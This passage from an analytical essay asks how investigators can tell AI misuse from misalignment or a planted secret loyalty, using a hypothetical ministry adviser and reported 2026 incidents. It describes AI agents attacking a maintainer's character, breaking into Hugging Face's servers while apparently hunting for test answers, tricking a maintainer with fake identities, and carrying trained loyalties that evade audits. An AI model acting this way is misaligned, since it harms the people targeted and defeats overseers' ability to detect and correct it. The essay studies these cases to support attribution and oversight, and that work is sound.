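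Registration figures don't measure how much work people got. Fanatical Futurist (2026) relays an early claim by the site of 377,000 users and just over 11,000 bounties, or about 34 users per bounty. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* more sceptically reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 members, and that only 13 per cent of users had connected a wallet. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) is a reporter's account of earning nothing on the site.

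There seems to be no public count of completed jobs, or of how many came from agents. The bounties are a poor guide because people can post on the board too. Futurism found that within a week, people looking for remote work had filled the board with advertisements for themselves.

Even a reliable count of jobs posted by agents wouldn't show whose goals the work served. An agent that hires someone to collect a parcel probably has a user who wants the parcel. One bounty titled "My AI Agent Wants a Video of Your Hand" offered $10, and the word "My" suggests that the agent had an owner. Unlike the TaskRabbit worker, whoever took the job would have known that an AI was supposedly involved, but they might not have known what the video was for.

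*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, which examined 303 bounties, compares RentAHuman to CAPTCHA-solving services such as the one in the GPT-4 test. Software can already buy human perception through those services, and RentAHuman also lets it buy physical action, which could be useful to an AI without a body. The comparison doesn't show that any AI has used the site for a purpose of its own.

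### An agent with a credit card

An AI agent that has money may still be unable to spend it. In May 2026 the mathematician Hannah Fry released a video about Cass, an agent she and her colleagues had built and given a credit card, access to social media and a list of tasks. When they asked it to buy paperclips, it failed to complete the purchase but ran up more than $100 in fees for the language model it used. According to *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, the fees were high because Cass sent the whole conversation back to the model for every small decision.

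Cass did better when it only had to ask people for things. It complained to the local council about potholes, contacted a member of parliament, and emailed a Guardian journalist to promote novelty mugs it had designed. Its builders had set the tasks and supplied the card, and Cass didn't have to pay anyone to read its messages. Cass also leaked every password and key it had onto a public website. Claw Times presents the leak as an example of what happens when people try to trick an agent. Published summaries of the experiment don't mention Cass hiring anyone.

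### What payment adds

An AI can get people to act by paying them, without changing their minds. Luna's employees don't need to agree with its choice of candles, and the person filming their hand doesn't need to know why anyone wants the video. The TaskRabbit worker was told a lie only because they asked a question, and would otherwise have needed no explanation.

Payment also makes any one person's refusal less important. The test agent that pressed a software maintainer to approve its code needed that person's agreement, and the maintainer had good reason to refuse. An agent hiring someone to collect a parcel can try another person if the first says no. If 34 people are available for a job and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking it without asking what it is for, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

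However, the people who take such jobs are rarely operators. They are more like the civil servant who moves the ministry's purchasing contracts, because they know they are working for someone else, even if they are wrong about who the client is or what the job is for. These cases show that an AI can act through people by paying them, but not that those people make the minister's mistake about who is in control.

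That mistake would be more likely if the money went to the operator. If Luna's shop started making $10,000 a month after rent and wages, and Andon Labs came to depend on that income, the founders would have a good reason to leave Luna in charge and approve whatever it recommended. They would probably think of the money as income from a tool they owned, so it wouldn't occur to them that an AI was paying them.

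Even then, Luna would be serving the goal the founders gave it for as long as they wanted a profit. A separate aim could show up when they wanted something else, such as to close the shop and end the lease early. If Luna still kept reporting good reasons to stay open, the founders' position would be much closer to the minister's.

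## Why misuse and misalignment look alike from outside

Outsiders know how Luna came to recommend a dismissal because Andon Labs described each step. A public inquiry into the health ministry would have less evidence. It would find the minister's signatures, the adviser's one-page papers and three years of contracts that moved work to the adviser, and it could explain them in at least three ways.

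The minister might have wanted to weaken the hospital unions and used the adviser to do it quietly, which would be misuse. The adviser might have been steering more work to itself, which would be misalignment. Or its manufacturer might have trained it to favour automation in order to sell more software, which would be a secret loyalty. In all three cases, the adviser puts automation at the top of the list, the paper mentions cost or waiting times, and the minister signs.

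Asking the minister wouldn't settle it. She would sincerely say that she had made the decisions herself whether her AI adviser had been faithful or had steered her without her noticing. She might say the same if she had misused it and was proud of the results. She might instead say that the AI had misled her, either because she had finally noticed a pattern or because she needed an excuse.

### Whose values an outcome expresses

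In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace doubts that a bad outcome always comes from one party's values. Besides misuse and misalignment, people often speak of accidents, in which nobody in power wanted the outcome but somebody made a mistake.

In Grace's example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy and would make the difference between a struggling company and a thriving one. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as people who believe climate change will be a catastrophe still buy petrol vans for their companies.

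In Grace's scenario, the AIs eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. The AIs' strange values prevail only because people like Bob knowingly took the deal. Legislators may also have left the decision to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and thinks this would be a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

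The counterfactual test gives a more detailed answer than any of the three labels. If the AIs had wanted something else, the future would have been different. If only Bob had refused, almost nothing would have changed, because his competitors would still have bought the system. If all the buyers had refused, the AIs would have gained nothing. The outcome therefore depended on both the AIs' values and the buyers' combined choice, though no single buyer had any control over it.

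Bob knows what he is giving up and accepts it, but the minister never agreed to give anything up, because she doesn't know that she is doing so. It therefore still makes sense to ask whether she or the adviser was behind the contracts, even if nobody outside can tell.

### Misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) suggests, as a provocation, dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AIs become agents, misusing one will increasingly mean telling it to carry out a task on its own. After that first instruction, its behaviour could look just like that of an AI nobody had instructed.

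Misuse and misalignment also need much of the same technical work. A company that monitors its AI for bad behaviour can use many of the same tools to monitor its users. Looking for an AI that will later change its behaviour is like looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted in training. Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave is like stopping a human from jailbreaking it.

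Ngo argues that, for policy, the distinction between misuse and misalignment matters less than which people are involved and how powerful they are. If companies let anyone download their models, terrorists might use them to build a bioweapon. But a state that builds bioweapons will have capable AI anyway, so open models might mostly help the defenders. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server is a very different problem from the same AI deployed throughout a major army.

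Ngo proposes the term *misaligned coalition* for a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. The humans or the AIs might lead it, or "nobody might know who's in charge". Ngo thinks we usually don't need to find out.

The term "misaligned coalition" suits a coup, where everyone can see that somebody is seizing power illegitimately, even if they can't tell whether the usurper controls the AI. It suits the ministry less well, because the minister isn't trying to seize anything and every contract is lawful. If she and her adviser are a misaligned coalition, she doesn't know she belongs to it, and Ngo doesn't explain what would make such a slow, legal transfer of power illegitimate.

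### The case of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an agent on their own machine, and nobody knew whose agent it was.

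Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and it published the hit piece 8 hours in. People need sleep, so this is good evidence that software was posting. It is much weaker evidence about whose idea the hit piece was. Someone could have started the session by telling the agent to hit back at anyone who got in its way, or sent it a one-line order just before it published the piece.

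The operator came forward anonymously that month and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. They also said that when the agent reported complaints, they told it to act more professionally. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Someone who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to tell the same story.

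The operator also released the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that the agent was supposed to read at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. It contained none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training.

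The file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, so nobody outside can be sure who wrote which lines. Some lines read like AI writing. The line about free speech misspells "amendment", which suggests a person wrote it. But the operator claimed not to know when that line or the one about not standing down had appeared. Both lines could help explain the attack.

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

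| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent wrote and published the attack without direction** | 75 per cent | It later apologised and attacked nobody else |
| **The operator ordered or approved the attack** | 20 per cent | The operator could message the agent at any time, and came forward late and anonymously |
| **A human wrote it while pretending to be an AI, or got a chatbot to write it** | 5 per cent | By one estimate, humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook |

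The 59-hour record, the speed of the research and the style of the writing are all evidence against a human pretending to be an AI. But they would look the same whether or not the operator had ordered the attack, so Shambaugh's odds of nearly four to one in favour of an undirected attack have to rest on weaker evidence about motive. A troll would probably have attacked more people and wouldn't have apologised. But someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which could have been a motive for staging the attack, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists more likely created it.

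The agent wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. The AI Incident Database lists both an unknown person and the agent, MJ Rathbun, as deployers. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents and rated their confidence about who had acted separately from their confidence about why. This incident was the only one in which they had low confidence even that an AI had acted autonomously.

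Whichever explanation is right, the operator wasn't serving an AI. If the operator's account is true, the agent carried out the attack itself, and the operator did little except leave it running. If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse. But the case shows how hard it is to work out who was behind an AI's actions. Shambaugh had a public record of what the agent did, its personality file, a statement from its operator and the skill to study them, and still thought there was a one-in-four chance that his preferred explanation was wrong. The minister's adviser works in private, so an inquiry would start with less evidence.

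### A break-in without a burglar

A few months later, another victim knew in detail what an AI had done but not who was responsible. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to "the attacker's agents" and suggests they ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Either possibility fits a person choosing a tool for a crime, and the company reported the break-in to the police.

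Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, about 700 agents took part and no human directed the attack, though humans had set the tasks and given the agents access to the systems they started from. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events, enough to reconstruct what the agents did but not to tell whether anyone had sent them.

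Even after investigators knew whose agents had carried out the attack, they disagreed about why. Hugging Face's analysis suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that they most often joined in out of curiosity about how the test was scored. OpenAI found that most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked their method. The break-in also differs from the minister's case because no human intermediary took part. But it shows that an attack with no human attacker can look like misuse to its victim.

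### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Studying the same conduct more closely may not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the inquiry into the ministry starts by treating misuse and misalignment as equally likely. It estimates that the pattern of contracts had a 0.30 probability of occurring if the minister misused her adviser and 0.28 if the adviser was misaligned. The probability of misuse is then 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.28), or about 52 per cent. Even ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength, all pointing towards misuse, would raise it only to 67 per cent.

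Suppose the inquiry gives a fresh copy of the adviser the same files without the minister's instructions. If the original adviser was only obeying her, the copy has a 10 per cent chance of still favouring automation. If the original was misaligned, the chance is 70 per cent. If the copy favours automation, the probability of misuse falls from 52 to about 13 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 76 per cent. The inquiry learns more from one rerun than from ten further details about the contracts because the two explanations predict different results for the rerun.

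Other kinds of evidence could help too, but different people hold them.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Full logs** | Whether the person asked for the outcome | The operator and the company that hosts the model |
| **Reruns with changed instructions** | Whether the outcome depends on what the person asked for | Anyone with the same model, files and instructions |
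| **Training history** | Whether somebody planted a preference | The developer |
| **Behaviour after someone else takes over** | Whether the outcome depended on that person | The organisation that uses the AI |

Logs are most useful when they contain an order. If the minister had written that she wanted to weaken the unions, the inquiry could stop there. If the logs contained only requests for advice, she might have been innocent, or she might have known that the adviser would recommend automation without her asking.

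A change of minister is a slow, imperfect natural experiment. If the contracts keep moving to the adviser, the old minister's wishes probably weren't the whole explanation. But the new minister might want the same thing, or the treasury might be pushing every minister in the same direction.

Reruns have already helped investigators understand real incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including the attempt to trick a software maintainer with fake identities. Faulty instructions partly explained these actions, but some agents did the same things with correct instructions. In a similar investigation at Anthropic, adding signs that an attack was unauthorised made one Claude model attack much less often.

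An AI's own explanations can be unreliable. In its July report on its incidents, Anthropic leaned towards operational failure as the explanation, partly because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. One of the models was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

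Investigators also have to find the right logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a victim sees what an agent does but not the account behind it. The company hosting the model sees the account and the text that passes through it, but not what the agent does elsewhere. Neither sees how the operator has set up the agent.

One proposal is to plant a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read. The company hosting the model can then search its logs from around that time for the signal. Because an operator might strip out such codes, the proposal also includes signals made from features the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. Neither method works if the operator runs the model on their own computers.

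Finding the account wouldn't show whose aims an agent was serving, because the account holder might say what MJ Rathbun's operator said. The logs could be more useful. If MJ Rathbun did read its personality file every session, the companies hosting its models should have received each version, and could have seen when the line about not standing down appeared and perhaps who added it. But the operator had switched between several companies, so none of them had the complete record, and they may not keep logs for long.

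Economists call a fact "non-verifiable" if the people involved can observe it but a third party, such as a court, can't confirm it. LaCroix lists this among the problems that arise when one party acts for another. The inquiry would have a harder problem. The minister doesn't know whose aims she has been serving, so even her full cooperation might not be enough.

### Loyalty to somebody else

The rerun can't distinguish misalignment from a secret loyalty, because in either case the adviser would probably keep favouring automation without the minister's instructions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term only for a loyalty that somebody gave a model intentionally. A secret loyalty would look like misalignment to the minister, since neither she nor anyone in her ministry wanted it, but the adviser would be working as the manufacturer intended.

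Even when people discover that a model favours someone, they may not know why. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. Musk runs xAI, so somebody might have planned this behaviour, but the company said it was unintended and came from information the model had about its origins.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three models of different sizes a secret loyalty to test whether auditors could find it. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would help a particular politician if acted on. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in no more than 2.5 per cent of similar conversations not meant to.

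Five ways of drawing out the loyalty through conversation, such as asking about it directly, failed on every model unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, direct questioning succeeded only 10 to 17 per cent of the time. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, it also got loyal-looking behaviour from models without the special training. The smallest of these behaved this way in 70 per cent of audits, compared with 40 per cent for its specially trained counterpart.

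Checking the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the share of planted examples fell. At the lowest share tested, about 3 per cent, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one planted example. But the developer normally holds that data and may be the party under suspicion. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that innocent-looking data can pass on hidden traits, so an inspector might read a planted example without recognising it.

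*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives some reasons why a planted loyalty may be easier to find than an accidental aim. Whoever planted it had to interfere with the training process, which may have left traces in logs or data. Someone would plausibly make an AI loyal to only a limited number of people and organisations, so auditors can test for each. They might also pretend to be a suspected beneficiary to see whether the AI treats them differently. But an attacker who knows how the auditors work can keep changing the model until it passes, and the beneficiary can use money and political power to help the AI.

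The inquiry can add secret loyalty to its calculation. Suppose misuse, misalignment and secret loyalty start out equally likely, and the pattern of contracts has a probability of 0.29 under secret loyalty. Suppose also that the adviser is as likely to still favour automation after the rerun under secret loyalty as under misalignment. If it does, the probability of misuse falls to 7 per cent, while misalignment is at 46 per cent and secret loyalty at 47 per cent.

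Then suppose a search of the training data has a 40 per cent chance of finding planted examples if there is a secret loyalty, and a 1 per cent chance of seeming to find some if there is not. If it finds them, the probability of a secret loyalty rises to 97 per cent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 35 per cent, so an unsuccessful search would do little to clear the manufacturer.

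### When it matters who was in charge

Ngo is mostly right about prevention. Hugging Face closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had attacked. Similarly, a ministry that made officials decide some cases before reading the adviser's papers would limit the harm from a hidden aim, whether that aim came from an accident of training or from the manufacturer. Giving the adviser access to fewer systems would also limit what a malicious minister could do with it.

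The difference matters more once something has gone wrong, because the remedies differ. If a minister misused her AI adviser, replacing her might solve the problem, but a misaligned adviser would go on pursuing its aims through her successor. Retraining could correct a misaligned adviser, but a malicious minister could find another tool. If the manufacturer had planted a secret loyalty in the adviser, asking the manufacturer to retrain it would leave the repair to the party that caused the problem.

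If there is a 52 per cent chance that the minister wanted the harm, replacing only the minister would leave the cause in place nearly half the time, and retraining only the adviser would do so slightly more than half the time. Doing both would cover misuse and misalignment, which supports Ngo's view that we often needn't know who was in charge. But there would be a 48 per cent chance that the dismissed minister hadn't wanted the harm.

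It also matters how many other people use the same AI. Suppose 200 ministries had the same AI adviser. If one minister had misused hers, the other 199 might be unaffected, but if the adviser was misaligned, all 200 might have the same problem. Even a 13 per cent chance of misalignment would then be worth investigating, because other ministers might be signing similar papers without suspecting anything.

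The threat of punishment can discourage people from misusing an AI or planting a loyalty in one, since they could lose their careers and freedom. This doesn't work when training produces a bad aim by accident, because nobody chose that aim.

Shambaugh thinks exactly how autonomous MJ Rathbun was is interesting to safety researchers but doesn't change what the case means for everyone else, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victims, but knowing who wrote the personality file would help anyone trying to prevent another attack. If the operator made it combative, other operators should write more careful instructions. If the agent made it combative through its own edits, letting agents rewrite their files could cause trouble even for careful operators.

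### Excuses and scapegoats

People who can't tell misuse from misalignment may excuse someone who wanted the harm or blame someone who had no effective control over it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how people in the UK and the US assign blame when a human and an AI are both involved. Participants read stories about stealing money by hacking bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

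| What happened in the story | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| **The human told the AI to hack the accounts** | 87 | 47 |
| **The human told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking** | 50 | 74 |
| **The AI told the human to hack the accounts** | 87 | 57 |
| **The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking** | 94 | 26 |

These participants knew exactly what had happened, but an inquiry wouldn't. Someone who had ordered the hacking could therefore escape much of the blame by persuading people that the AI had chosen it. If the ratings are a guide, the human's blame would fall from 87 to 50. The guilty person wouldn't also need to persuade anyone that the AI was plotting to take over, because the human's blame was almost the same, at 49, when the AI had also chosen the goal in order to gain power.

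The people in these stories who followed an AI's instructions received more blame than the AI did. This might count against the minister too, but it is hard to be sure, because those people knew they were hacking bank accounts, whereas she signed lawful contracts for defensible reasons.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over the system. The person's role is like that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person absorbs blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

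In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But her job was to supervise a machine that seldom needed her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

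The minister's formal control would make her an obvious person to blame, and the law on innocent agency would probably lead prosecutors to her first. But with forty papers a day and hospitals that couldn't buy supplies without the adviser, she had much less effective control than her signature suggests. She could still be at fault for letting that happen, and MJ Rathbun's operator could be at fault for leaving an agent unsupervised, even without wanting an attack. Carelessness is a different fault from misuse, though, and usually calls for a milder punishment.

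Suppose a hundred ministers come before inquiries with the same evidence as in the two-way example, and 52 of them misused their advisers. Treating all the ministers alike would mean either wrongly blaming 48 or wrongly excusing 52. If the inquiries instead reran the advisers and excused only the ministers whose advisers still favoured automation, they would wrongly excuse about 5. They would also wrongly blame about 14 whose misaligned advisers happened not to favour automation in the rerun.
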